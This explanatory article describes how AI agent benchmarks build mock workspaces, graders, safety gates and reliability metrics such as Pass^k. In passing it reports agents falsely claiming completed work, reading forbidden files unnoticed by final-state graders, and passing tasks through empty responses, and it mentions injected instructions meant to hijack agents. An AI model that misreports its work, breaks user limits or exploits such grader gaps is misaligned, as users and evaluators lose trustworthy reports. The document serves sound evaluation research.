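# Testing whether AI agents can be trusted: human-written scenarios and automatically generated mock workspaces

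## How an agent is tested in a workspace

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools, commands that let it read a file, run a script, search the web or send an email. Such agents now work on people's documents, inboxes, calendars and customer records, where a mistake can delete a file or send a message to the wrong person. Researchers therefore test agents in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment where mistakes harm nobody, and score what happens there. Writing these tests by hand takes a lot of work. In 2025 and 2026 several groups began to generate them automatically, mostly with language models that write the instruction, the files, the imitation software and the scoring code. The generated tests are also used to train agents, which practise on them and learn from their scores.

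Much of this work concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that Peter Steinberger published in 2025, and the many programs modelled on it. OpenClaw is a harness, the software that gives a language model tools, memory and a loop to act in. Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is another. Any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's engineering post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) points out. The harness can affect scores considerably. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 1,040 tasks in eight harnesses and one bare baseline loop, and the model's average score ranged from 53.2 to 69.0 per cent.

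### One task from start to finish

*ClawGym* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user tells the agent to search a project folder for every CSV file (a table saved as plain text) whose name contains "sales". The agent must merge the rows into one file, add a column called source_file that records which file each row came from, and save the result as sales_report.csv in an output folder.

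Before the agent starts, the testers set up its workspace, the files, folders and services that it can read and change during the task. The data they load in advance are called fixtures. In the example, the fixtures are sales_north.csv with 40 rows, sales_south.csv with 60 rows, and inventory.csv, which is irrelevant to the request. In ClawGym, a language model generates files like these for each task, so the test doesn't use real users' records.

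The agent then makes its tool calls. It might list the folder, open the two sales files, notice that one has a column called "amount" where the other has "total", write a short script that reconciles and joins them, run the script, and open the output to check it. Any call may change the workspace, and Bai and colleagues write this as

$$s_t = \mathcal{F}(s_{t-1}, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the workspace after it, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the rule by which tools alter that state. After the last of $H$ actions the workspace is in its final state, $s_H$. The agent may also leave a closing message, $y$, to tell the user that the report is ready.

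A grader turns the finished run into a score. It can be code, a written rubric, a model, or some mixture of these. ClawGym's grader is a function

$$v = \mathcal{V}(s_0, s_H, y), \qquad 0 \le v \le 1,$$

so it has the workspace before the run, the workspace after it, and the closing message to go on. For the sales task, a code grader could make five checks: that sales_report.csv is in the output folder, that it has a source_file column, that each row names the right source, that there are 100 rows, and that none of them comes from the inventory. Each separately checked criterion is a rubric item. ClawGym's code score is simply the share of checks that the run passes. An agent that merged the files correctly but forgot the extra column would fail two of the five and score 0.6.

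If the user also wants a short summary for the sales manager, code can't easily check whether it is clear and true to the figures. Testers usually leave such qualities to an LLM judge, a language model that scores output that fixed rules cannot score. In ClawGym, the judge rates each quality on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. When a task has both kinds of check, the code counts for 70% of the total score and the judge for 30%. An agent that got 0.6 from the code and 0.5 from the judge would score 0.57 overall.

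The user might also ask the agent to email the report to the manager. To avoid sending real email, the testers run a mock service, a small program that imitates a real service and holds invented data. A mock mail server accepts the request, stores the message in its own database, and returns a confirmation without delivering the message.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps three records of a run with mock services: a trace of the agent's tool calls and what it saw in return, an audit log of the requests each service actually received, as recorded by the service itself, and a snapshot of the workspace at the end. The agent cannot see the trace or the log while it works, and the grading scripts and reference answers enter the sandbox only after it has stopped.

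These records are needed because an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight, when the outcome that counts is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For the emailed sales report, the audit log shows whether the mail server received a message to the manager with the report attached.

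The trace also records actions that don't change the final state. Suppose a user tells the agent to keep out of a folder of salary data, but the agent reads it anyway and then produces a perfect report. Reading a file does not change it, so a grader that only compared the workspace before and after would give full marks. Bai and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that different agents can finish the same job by different valid routes, which makes the route hard to grade consistently, and they leave the safety and efficiency of intermediate steps to future work. Anthropic gives similar advice, because graders that require a fixed sequence of tool calls penalise good solutions that the designers did not foresee. Ye and colleagues grade both the result and the agent's conduct. Their approach seems better for anything a user has forbidden, because the grader can accept different routes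 and still check that the agent never opened the salary folder.

### Two senses of trustworthiness

In this field, "trustworthy" can describe either an agent that consistently finishes the job within the limits the user has set, or an evaluation whose scores can be believed. Claw-Eval, by Ye and colleagues, applies the word to the evaluation in its subtitle, *Towards Trustworthy Evaluation of Autonomous Agents*, but much of what it measures concerns the agent's reliability, including whether the agent respects constraints and recovers from errors.

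A useless agent can pass a badly designed test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, a benchmark with a section in which the agent handles airline customers' requests under the airline's rules. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and decline. An agent that returned only empty responses passed those tasks because it never changed a ticket. It passed 38 per cent of the airline section overall, while an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, passed 35 per cent.

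Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for believing a score. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The silent airline agent passed without knowing anything about ticket rules, so its test lacked task validity. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the grader means that the agent succeeded. A grader for the sales task that looked only for a file called sales_report.csv would lack outcome validity, because an empty file with that name would earn full marks. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist based on these conditions and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

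A capable agent can also fail because the test is faulty. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the computations behind published research. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95 per cent. The first score badly understated the agent's ability, although not all of the difference can be attributed to grading.

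### Who writes the task, and what its world is made of

The designers of a workspace test make two separate choices that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people or a language model create the tasks. In a human-curated task, people wrote or selected the instruction, the workspace and the grading criteria, and then checked them; in a synthesised task, a language model generated all of these. The second choice is whether the agent works with real software and data or with mock services and invented data. A task written by people is not necessarily more realistic than a generated one.

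People wrote or selected Claw-Eval's 300 tasks and checked them, but the email, calendar and customer-record systems in those tasks are mock services. ClawEnvKit, in which a language model writes the tasks, began with a library of 15 services that Li and colleagues took entirely from Claw-Eval, so the two benchmarks share much of the same mock environment. A language model also wrote ClawGym's tasks, most of which use mock files.

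The same contrast exists among tasks built from real materials. According to the survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), SWE-bench takes problem reports that developers posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, gives the agent the code each report refers to, and runs tests on the repaired version. SWE-smith also starts from real GitHub code, but its pipeline plants bugs automatically and uses test runs to filter the resulting tasks.

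| | Real software or data | Mock services or invented data |
|---|---|---|
| **People write the task** | SWE-bench | Claw-Eval |
| **A model or program writes the task** | SWE-smith | ClawGym, ClawEnvKit |

The columns are less clearly separated than the rows, and realism is better thought of as a matter of degree. About 50 of the 1,040 tasks that Li and colleagues generated have the agent fetch pages from the live web, and a sandboxed copy of a code repository contains real code but lacks the coworkers and customers who would normally surround it.

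A mock workspace is useful even when testers could use a real one, because its services start from the same data every time, are always available, and respond predictably. Two agents tested a month apart therefore face the same problem. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's environment on release and advise against relying on websites that keep changing. But mock workspaces are also simpler than the ones people use. Li and colleagues list what their mock services leave out, including login procedures, usage limits that depend on the customer's subscription, interfaces that change from one version to the next, and mailboxes with a real history. Xu and colleagues see this tradeoff across the whole field, with designers generally giving up some realism to gain more control over a task.

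It matters who writes the tasks, first because people are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that a person needs about two hours to write a task, or 208 hours for 104 tasks, the size of the Claw-Eval version they used for comparison. Their own pipeline produced 104 tasks in 1.8 hours, and the full set of 1,040 cost about 80 dollars in fees for the model that wrote them. The two-hour figure is rough, but even a large error in it would leave the pipeline far faster. The difference is greater for training. ClawGym contains 13,500 tasks, which at two hours each would take one person about 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of full-time work.

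However, generated tasks may be unsound. The grader may measure something different from what the instruction specifies, or the agent may lack a tool that the job requires. In the sales example, a generated grader might look for a column called "origin" when the instruction specified source_file, and every competent agent would fail. Human authors also create mismatches between instruction and grader, although Li and colleagues regard the problem as specific to automatic generation because a human author controls all the parts together and naturally keeps them consistent. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a job AI agents can complete, in which the instructions set a score to reach but the grader required agents to exceed it. Agents that followed the instructions scored lower than agents that ignored the stated goal.

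With automatic generation, more tasks go out without a person having read them. Bai and colleagues had people rate a random sample of 50 of their training tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters gave 4.46 for whether the request was reasonable and 3.92 for the quality of the grader. The lowest score, 3.50, was for whether an agent could carry out the task in the workspace provided.

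## What a trustworthiness score contains

Ye and colleagues give each run in Claw-Eval a single number, built from three parts. Completion measures how much of the job the agent did, safety whether it kept to the task's rules, and robustness whether it recovered when its tools failed. The formula is

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}}),$$

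and each part lies between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues use the same formula in ClawEnvKit. Consistency, which a user would also want to know about, is missing from the formula because a single run cannot show it. Testers have to repeat the task and compare the results.

### Completion

Completion is a weighted sum of rubric items, about seven per task in Claw-Eval. In one task the agent gets an eight-minute video. It has to find the moment when a person operates a machine next to a white wall, and then crop a frame so that a passing subject sits in the centre. The timing counts for 0.4 of completion, the cropped picture for 0.5, and the existence of the picture file for 0.1. One agent named an interval that overlapped only partly with the correct one, which earned 0.25. A judge gave its picture 0.5, and the file existed, so its completion was

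$$0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.45.$$

No tool had failed, so robustness was 1 and the run scored 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.56.

Ye and colleagues count a run as a pass if its score reaches 0.75. For an agent that has broken no safety rule and has a robustness of 1, that means 0.8 × completion + 0.2 ≥ 0.75, or a completion of at least 0.6875. Such an agent can pass while missing nearly a third of the rubric's weight. The sales report from the previous section has five equally weighted checks. An agent that left out the source_file column would fail two checks, score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68, and fail the task. An agent that left out ten rows of sales would fail only one check, score 0.84, and pass, though the sales manager might consider the missing sales the more serious error. Task authors can reduce this problem by putting more weight on the items that matter most.

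Some designers give no partial credit. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each task has several checks worth 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so one failed check fails the whole run. This suits refunds, where paying the right amount to the wrong customer is still a failure. But a near miss scores the same as a run that achieved nothing, and a single faulty check makes a task impossible to pass.

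### Robustness

To measure robustness, testers use error injection: they make a chosen share of tool calls fail on purpose. Ye and colleagues then take the tool types that failed at least once, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{errored}}$, and the ones among them from which the agent later got a successful response, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{recovered}}$:

$$s_{\text{robustness}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{|\mathcal{T}_{\text{recovered}}|}{|\mathcal{T}_{\text{errored}}|} & \text{if } |\mathcal{T}_{\text{errored}}| > 0, \\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

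Suppose the email, calendar and customer-record tools each fail at some point, and the agent recovers from the email and calendar failures but gives up on customer records. Its robustness is 2/3, which lowers its score by about 0.07. An agent that recovered from none of the failures would need a completion score of 0.9375 to pass.

Ye and colleagues count tool types because they want to reward agents for working around each kind of failure, and they regard ten retries of the same broken call as mere persistence. Their definition only partly achieves this, because any later success with the tool counts as recovery, and repeating a call will usually succeed if failures are random. In ClawEnvKit, Li and colleagues make 25 per cent of calls fail. If each call fails independently, three retries will all fail only 1.6 per cent of the time.

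That may explain why Li and colleagues report a robustness of 100.0 for all eight models and every harness they tested. They define robustness slightly differently, as the share of injected errors from which the agent recovered. Every agent may have retried until it succeeded, or the measure may miss agents that gave up, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which. Either way, a component can't help rank agents if its value is the same for all of them.

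The main Claw-Eval results have a similar problem for a simpler reason. Ye and colleagues ran them with an injection rate of 0, so no tool type had an injected error and robustness was 1 by definition. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2).$$

Every run that breaks no safety rule automatically gets 0.2, even if the agent does nothing. The score also shrinks differences in completion by a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 80.4 per cent on the text-based tasks, which would correspond to an average completion of 75.5 per cent if none of its runs had broken a safety rule. So the headline scores reflect completion and safety, with a constant added, but not recovery from errors.

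### Safety as a gate

Safety multiplies the rest of the score, and Li and colleagues state that it is either 0 or 1. An agent with a completion of 0.9 and a robustness of 1 scores 0.92 if it keeps to the rules. If it takes one forbidden action, its safety and its score both fall to 0.

The argument for this design is that good work should not make up for a serious violation. Ye and colleagues say that an agent that completes a task brilliantly but leaks confidential data has not succeeded. If safety were one term in a sum, high scores on the other terms could offset a leak. EvalClaw, a website that describes a scoring scheme for agent add-ons, gives safety a weight of 0.20 in such a sum, so a package with a safety score of zero could still score 0.80 overall if it did perfectly on everything else. The scheme avoids this in the worst cases by disqualifying any package that triggers a "critical"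 safety event.

The safety gate can change a ranking. In ClawEnvKit, Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly higher completion than GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model from OpenAI (49.7 against 48.9 per cent). But GPT-5-nano passed the safety gate more often (93.3 against 87.3 per cent of cases) and had the higher overall score (54.9 against 52.4).

One objection to a 0-or-1 safety gate is that it penalizes trivial and grave violations equally. In ClawEnvKit, a run scores zero if the agent calls a forbidden action or if a prohibited keyword appears in its output. An agent that deletes a customer's records therefore gets the same score as one that uses a word it was supposed to avoid, and a second violation doesn't lower the score further. A false alarm from a badly written safety rule also reduces the whole run's score to zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that engineers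 in safety-critical fields weigh failures by their consequences and set target probabilities for the catastrophic ones. A 0-or-1 gate can't make these distinctions. Reserving the gate for critical events, as EvalClaw does, would help, but someone has to decide in advance which events are critical.

I worry more about averaging the scores after the gate has been applied. Within a run, the gate stops high completion from making up for a safety violation, but across runs the average allows it. In Li and colleagues' comparison of harnesses, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, NemoClaw had the highest score, 69.0, ahead of Claude Code with 67.0. Yet NemoClaw failed the safety gate in about one case in eight, and Claude Code in about one in nineteen. NemoClaw's higher completion (74.2 against 64.1 per cent) more than made up for its extra violations. A company choosing between the two should look at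 the safety rate before the overall score, and benchmarks should always publish both.

### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent can solve a task on Monday and fail the same task on Tuesday. This happens even when testers set the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, to zero, as Ye and colleagues did for the models they tested. They therefore ran each task three times and reported three figures. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score on task $i$ in trial $j$, with $N$ tasks, $k$ trials of each, and a pass mark $\tau$ of 0.75. Then

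$$\text{Average Score} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij},$$

$$\text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_j s_{ij}\ge\tau\Big], \qquad \text{Pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\min_j s_{ij}\ge\tau\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. So Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent passed at least once in k trials, and Pass^k is the share that it passed every time.

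The average isn't enough, because agents that behave differently can have the same one. An agent that always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest could have the same average as one that solves any task 80 per cent of the time.

| | Average pass rate | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.992 | 0.512 |

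The second agent passes all three trials of a task with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and fails all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Which agent is better depends on whether anyone can check the work. A programmer with good tests can run the second agent several times and keep the version that works. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced Pass^k, describes Pass@k as suited to code generation, where tests can identify the correct attempt, and Pass^k as suited to customer service, where the agent gets one attempt per customer. For unsupervised work the first agent is usually preferable, since its user can learn which tasks not to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists predictability, whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail, as a separate dimension of reliability, but Claw-Eval's formula doesn't include it.

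ClawBench, which also runs every task three times, argues that users experience an agent's worst run rather than its average. This is a little too strong, because a user who runs a task once won't necessarily get the worst run. But someone who relies on an agent every day will eventually get a bad run, which can do more damage than many good runs can repair.

Pass^3 from three trials is a rough measure. An agent that solves a task half the time has a 12.5 per cent chance of passing all three trials and looking perfectly consistent on that task. An agent that solves it 90 per cent of the time has a 27 per cent chance of failing at least once. With more trials the estimate improves. If the agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, *τ-bench* estimates Pass^k for the task as

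$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials in which every trial succeeded. With 16 successes in 20 trials, the estimate of Pass^3 is 560/1,140, or 0.49. With only three trials there is just one group of three, so each task counts as either 1 or 0, and an agent that succeeded twice gets no more credit than one that never did. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) deals with this by comparing the number of successes on each task before and after a change to the agent, which can pick up an improvement from one success to two.

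The average score can also be steady while results on individual tasks vary. Bai and colleagues ran two models five times each on 50 ClawGym tasks and found that the standard deviation of the mean score between runs was at most one percentage point. They conclude that testers don't need many repeated runs to compare models. That is reasonable for comparing averages, but gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. Ye and colleagues suggest that standard deviation and Pass^3 capture the same kind of reliability, but their results include a counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 80.8 per cent of the general tasks at least once. Gemini's average varied less between trials (0.5 points against 1.2), yet it passed only 55.9 per cent of the tasks every time, while Opus 4.6 passed 70.8 per cent.

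The gap persists in newer models. Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of their 507 tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average pass rate, 66.5 per cent, but passed only 47.5 per cent of tasks in all 20 trials. With an equal chance of passing every task, it would have passed all 20 trials on only about 0.03 per cent of them, so it is much closer to the first imaginary agent than to the second. About 71 per cent of its successful runs came from tasks that it never failed. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, was much less consistent. It passed 51.7 per cent of runs. It solved 89.4 per cent of tasks at least once but only 10.9 per cent every time, so its results varied between trials on almost four tasks in five.

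*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three between Pass@3 and Pass^3. A low Pass^3 can also come from an agent that fails consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had a Pass^3 of zero on one group of tasks, and the same failures recurred across attempts. Readers therefore need both Pass@k and Pass^k, because only the difference between them shows how many tasks the agent passes only some of the time. A large difference may also suggest that training could make the agent's occasional successes more frequent, although *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that Pass@k neither predicts nor limits what an agent can do after training.

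### What happened when tools failed

Ye and colleagues tested recovery in a separate experiment on three models by raising the share of failing tool calls from 0 to 0.6. The failures were a mixture of 429 errors (too many requests), 500 errors (internal server faults) and slow responses. Pass@3 hardly changed as the failures increased, but Pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 kept a Pass^3 of 56.5 per cent.

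Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent can be capable without being consistent. The agents still usually completed the tasks at least once in three attempts, but they no longer did so every time. A company whose software sometimes times out should therefore expect an agent to do worse than its score in a fault-free test suggests.

However, part of the contrast is just arithmetic. Suppose the injected errors reduce an agent's chance of passing a task from 95 to 85 per cent. Pass@3 barely moves, from 99.99 to 99.7 per cent, but Pass^3 drops 24 points, from 85.7 to 61.4 per cent. A modest loss in single-run success can thus produce the whole pattern, without any separate quality called consistency. The scoring formula may add to the fall, because robustness can drop below 1 once errors occur, and the agent then needs a higher completion to pass. Reporting the average completion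 at each failure rate would show how much the errors damaged the work itself.

Ye and colleagues also observe that the models with the best scores in the fault-free test did not necessarily lose the least when faults were introduced, and infer that robustness is an independent ability. With only three models, the evidence for this is suggestive at most.

The experiment measures how steadily an agent keeps working when its tools fail openly and temporarily. A 500 error, for example, shows that a call has failed, and the next call may well succeed. Ye and colleagues leave two harder kinds of disturbance to future work. One is misleading data, such as a customer database that returns last year's address with no sign that it is out of date. The other is an adversary, such as someone who emails the agent instructions meant to take control of it. An agent that believed everything it read could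 still get a perfect robustness score, because the score covers only how it handles failed calls.

The definition also penalizes sensible responses to permanent failures. If the calendar service is down for the day, a sensible agent tells the user and stops, but it counts as having failed to recover because it never gets a successful response from the calendar. Outside a test, blindly retrying a payment request that timed out could charge the customer twice, because the first request may already have gone through. The robustness score would count the second attempt as a recovery, and only a separate check on the number of payments would catch the mistake.

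### Scoring the final state or the whole run

All of these measures depend on what the tester chooses to examine. Bai and colleagues score only the final state and any closing message, so that no agent loses marks for taking an unexpected but valid route. Final-state scoring is also simple, since the tester only needs to describe what a finished job looks like.

This choice removes two of the three parts of Claw-Eval's score. ClawGym's formula doesn't measure robustness, because the final files don't show whether a tool failed or how the agent responded. Safety is mostly absent as well. A grader can detect a missing file if someone wrote a check for it, but an agent that deleted a folder and then restored it from a copy gets the same score as one that never deleted it, provided their final files are identical. ClawGym leaves both parts to later work, so its score is best read as a measure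 of completion alone.

Final-state scoring can also catch side effects. Li, Ko and colleagues accept any route to the right result, but they check the databases behind the services for changes that shouldn't be there. If a customer asks for a refund on one item, the checks confirm that the refund exists and that the agent hasn't changed the records of other items or customers. A duplicate payment would also fail the task. The researchers found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions that changed the data, so neither a successful tool call nor a confident closing message was good evidence that the agent had done the job. Detecting actions that leave no lasting change, such as reading a private file, still requires a record of the run.

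Scoring the whole run makes it possible to check such actions, but only the ones someone thought of. If a rule forbids opening the salary folder but its author forgot about the backup copy in another folder, an agent that reads the copy keeps its full safety score. Claw-Eval's formula also gives no credit for efficiency, although the trace contains the information needed to measure it, so an agent that makes 200 calls to find one email can score as well as one that makes three.

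## Scenarios written and checked by people

A grader detects only what its author thought to look for, so a test depends heavily on the people who write and check it. Claw-Eval is a useful example because Ye and colleagues published their procedure along with the tasks, graders and mock data.

### How Claw-Eval's authors make a task

An author first chooses an ability to test, then writes the instruction, lists the tools and files the agent will need, and drafts a scoring plan. The team then builds the environment, which may include mock services, documents, or a simulated user for the agent to question. At the same time, the team turns the scoring plan into rubric items and decides which code can check and which need an LLM judge.

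A second author reviews the instruction, environment and rubric for mistakes, omissions, and anything that might give away the answer. Finally, the team runs the task on several frontier models (the most capable available at the time). These pilot runs can reveal problems that a reviewer might miss. In the sales example, the instruction and rubric might look correct, and only a pilot run would show that the mock mail server rejects attachments. The team also uses the pilot runs to check that the rubric separates good work from bad and that the task is neither trivial nor practically impossible. It revises or discards any task that fails these checks.

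This screening affects what the final scores mean. Ordinary office work includes many trivial jobs, so a benchmark without them makes agents look worse than they would on a normal day. On the other hand, a task that every pilot model failed may have been sound but too hard for the models of the time, and discarding it makes the benchmark easier. A score of 70 per cent on Claw-Eval therefore doesn't mean an agent can do 70 per cent of someone's job.

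The 300 tasks fall into nine categories in three groups:

| Group | Categories | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General | Easy (71), medium (47), hard (43) | 161 |
| Multimodal | Video (53), documents and images (22), code that produces visual output (26) | 101 |
| Dialogue | Science and technology (10), social science (13), business (15) | 38 |

Ye and colleagues wrote 250 of the tasks from scratch. They took the other 50 from six existing benchmarks, including 14 from PinchBench, a test for OpenClaw agents, and 12 from FinanceQA, a test of financial analysis. They rebuilt the environments for these 50 tasks but kept the original prompts and scoring criteria, so any faults in those criteria carry over to Claw-Eval.

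The tasks have 2,159 rubric items in total. To check the rubrics, Ye and colleagues had two people audit 180 tasks scored at least partly by an LLM judge. The auditors found that 94.4 per cent of the rubrics matched the ability the task's author wanted to test, 96.1 per cent covered the main conditions for success, and 97.2 per cent relied on evidence available to the grader. Rubrics for multimodal tasks did slightly worse, with 92 per cent meeting each of the first two criteria. The faults were mostly vague boundaries for partial credit and criteria with an unclear scope.

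These results are good, but ten of the 180 tasks still have a rubric that measures something other than the intended ability, and none of the three questions is directly about whether correct work could fail.

### Results for 14 models

Ye and colleagues tested 14 models that were available in early 2026, all in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, with an overall Pass^3 of 70.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 81.4 per cent. "Overall" covers only the general and dialogue tasks, because five of the models cannot process images. On the multimodal tasks, Opus 4.6 had a Pass^3 of 24.8 per cent. If all 300 tasks count equally, Opus 4.6 passed about 55 per cent of them every time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

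For six of the models, Ye and colleagues also compared results on the general tasks by difficulty. An easy task might involve one query to one service, while a hard task can involve several business systems or specialist work such as financial compliance. All six models became less reliable at each step from easy to hard. Their Pass^3 on easy tasks ranged from 14 to 75 per cent. On the hard tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 65.1 per cent, or 28 out of 43. With so few hard tasks, a ten-point drop in one model could be partly luck. A decline in all six is better evidence, although they all attempted the same tasks. The cause is harder to identify, because the hard tasks need both longer chains of tool calls and more specialist reasoning.

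The models' ranking also depends on the kind of work. MiMo V2 Omni, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, passed 52.2 per cent of the general tasks every time but only 15.8 per cent of the dialogues, a large gap even with just 38 dialogues. Other changes in rank depend on very few tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came seventh on general tasks and tied for second in dialogue, but three more general tasks would have brought it level with fourth place. GPT 5.4 led the multimodal group by 26 tasks to 25. Ye and colleagues conclude that no model is best at every kind of work, which seems right, but such small differences are a poor basis for a buyer's choice between two models.

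The dialogue tasks imitate a professional consultation. A language model plays a client who reveals important facts only when the agent asks about them, for up to eight rounds. Across 13 models, Pass^3 had almost no correlation with the number of rounds (r = 0.07) but a strong correlation with the quality of the agent's questions (r = 0.87). Ye and colleagues measured quality by how targeted the questions were and how logically they followed from one another.

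It makes sense that a few good questions are worth more than many poor ones, but both figures need caution. Most models averaged between three and five rounds, so the comparison can't show much about very short or very long conversations. The rubrics for these tasks award marks for gathering information as well as for the final answer, so good questions raise the score even if they don't improve the answer. This scoring accounts for part of the strong correlation.

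### Planning over many steps

Many workspace tasks are long-horizon, meaning they require many dependent steps, so early mistakes carry forward. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions often depend on evidence in other files and on its own earlier changes. If an agent merges the wrong file at the third step of the sales task, its totals can be wrong even if it does everything else correctly.

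Small error rates become serious over a long task. An agent that has a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right and can't correct its mistakes will complete 20 steps without an error only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the figure rises to 82 per cent. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so a long task also tests whether the agent checks its work and changes its plan when something goes wrong.

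However, a task can be long without requiring much planning. An agent that renames 200 files repeats the same simple step 200 times. If the instruction lists every step, its writer has already done the planning. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) criticises other benchmarks for such detailed instructions. Its benchmark, Toolathlon, uses short and rather vague requests, but the agent can work out what the user wants from what is already in the workspace.

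In one Toolathlon task, a user asks the agent to update the candidate records in Notion, a note-taking and database application, from a set of CVs. The user adds an instruction for candidates who applied for positions that are no longer open. The user doesn't explain how to format the records or where to find out which positions are open. The agent has to infer the format from the existing records and search Notion for the status of each job. An agent that starts filling in records immediately may have to redo them all.

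In another task, the agent collects students' programming homework from email, runs each program, and enters a mark in Canvas, a teaching platform. A program gets 10 if it runs without errors and 0 otherwise. Some students have submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts. An agent that marks each email as it reads it could enter a mark for an outdated version, so a sensible agent would sort the submissions before marking any.

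Toolathlon has 108 tasks of this kind, which together use 32 applications and 604 tools. Each task takes about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. The applications are real, and some run in local containers so that the testers can create a course with dozens of students and reset it after each run. Each task has its own script that checks the final result. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate, at 38.6 per cent. The best model with openly available weights, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reached 20.1 per cent. Both models now have successors, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Li, Zhao and colleagues also found that all the models had trouble with long contexts and with keeping track of errors in their tool calls, and these findings may stay relevant for longer than the scores.

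Real applications also make the test less repeatable. Some Toolathlon tasks require current information, such as the shareholders of the chip company NVIDIA, and the grading script looks up the correct answer at the time of the test. This keeps the answer up to date, but it goes against Zhu and colleagues' advice to freeze a benchmark's environment on release.

### What expert knowledge adds

Computer science researchers and senior undergraduates wrote the Toolathlon tasks, including those about finance and personnel records. People who do such work every day know things that an outsider could easily miss, such as which spreadsheet the figures in a monthly report come from and which of three similar drafts the team treats as final.

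In *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to build tasks around this sort of knowledge. They collected descriptions of real work through a questionnaire and reduced them to 154 typical scenarios. Then 25 annotators, matched to five jobs such as logistics manager and backend developer, turned the scenarios into 388 tasks. For each task they wrote an instruction, a reference answer and about 19 rubric items, and experts cross-checked the results.

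The annotators also drew a dependency graph for each task, which maps the files that an agent must use and the links between them. A task involves about five of these files on average, in a workspace of about 4,100. Many of the other files are irrelevant, and some are traps. A folder might contain report_v1, report_reviewed and report_final, and an agent that uses the wrong one can produce a well-written summary of outdated figures. Someone who read only the summary would probably not notice. The judge in Workspace-Bench, itself an agent, also receives the trace and compares the files that the tested agent used with the annotators' graph.

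Tang and colleagues found that agents were much better at identifying the right files than at working out how those files relate. Agents also did badly on tasks that required tracing a file's history or combining different file formats. Most failed rubric items involved missing content or faulty reasoning, and relatively few involved the format of the output.

To save money, Tang and colleagues ran their experiments on a subset of 100 tasks. The best combination of harness and model satisfied about 60 per cent of the rubric items, and 15 combinations averaged 45.1 per cent. Agents averaged 51.4 per cent on easy tasks and 35.7 per cent on hard ones. Twenty human experts, who could use agents as assistants, satisfied 80.7 per cent and did about as well on hard tasks as on easy ones.

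People scored 80.7 per cent, so most of the rubric items must be achievable, and impossible demands can't explain all of the agents' lower scores. The remaining fifth could reflect human mistakes, or rubric items that a competent professional would reasonably ignore. More benchmarks for agents should include a human comparison like this, since few do.

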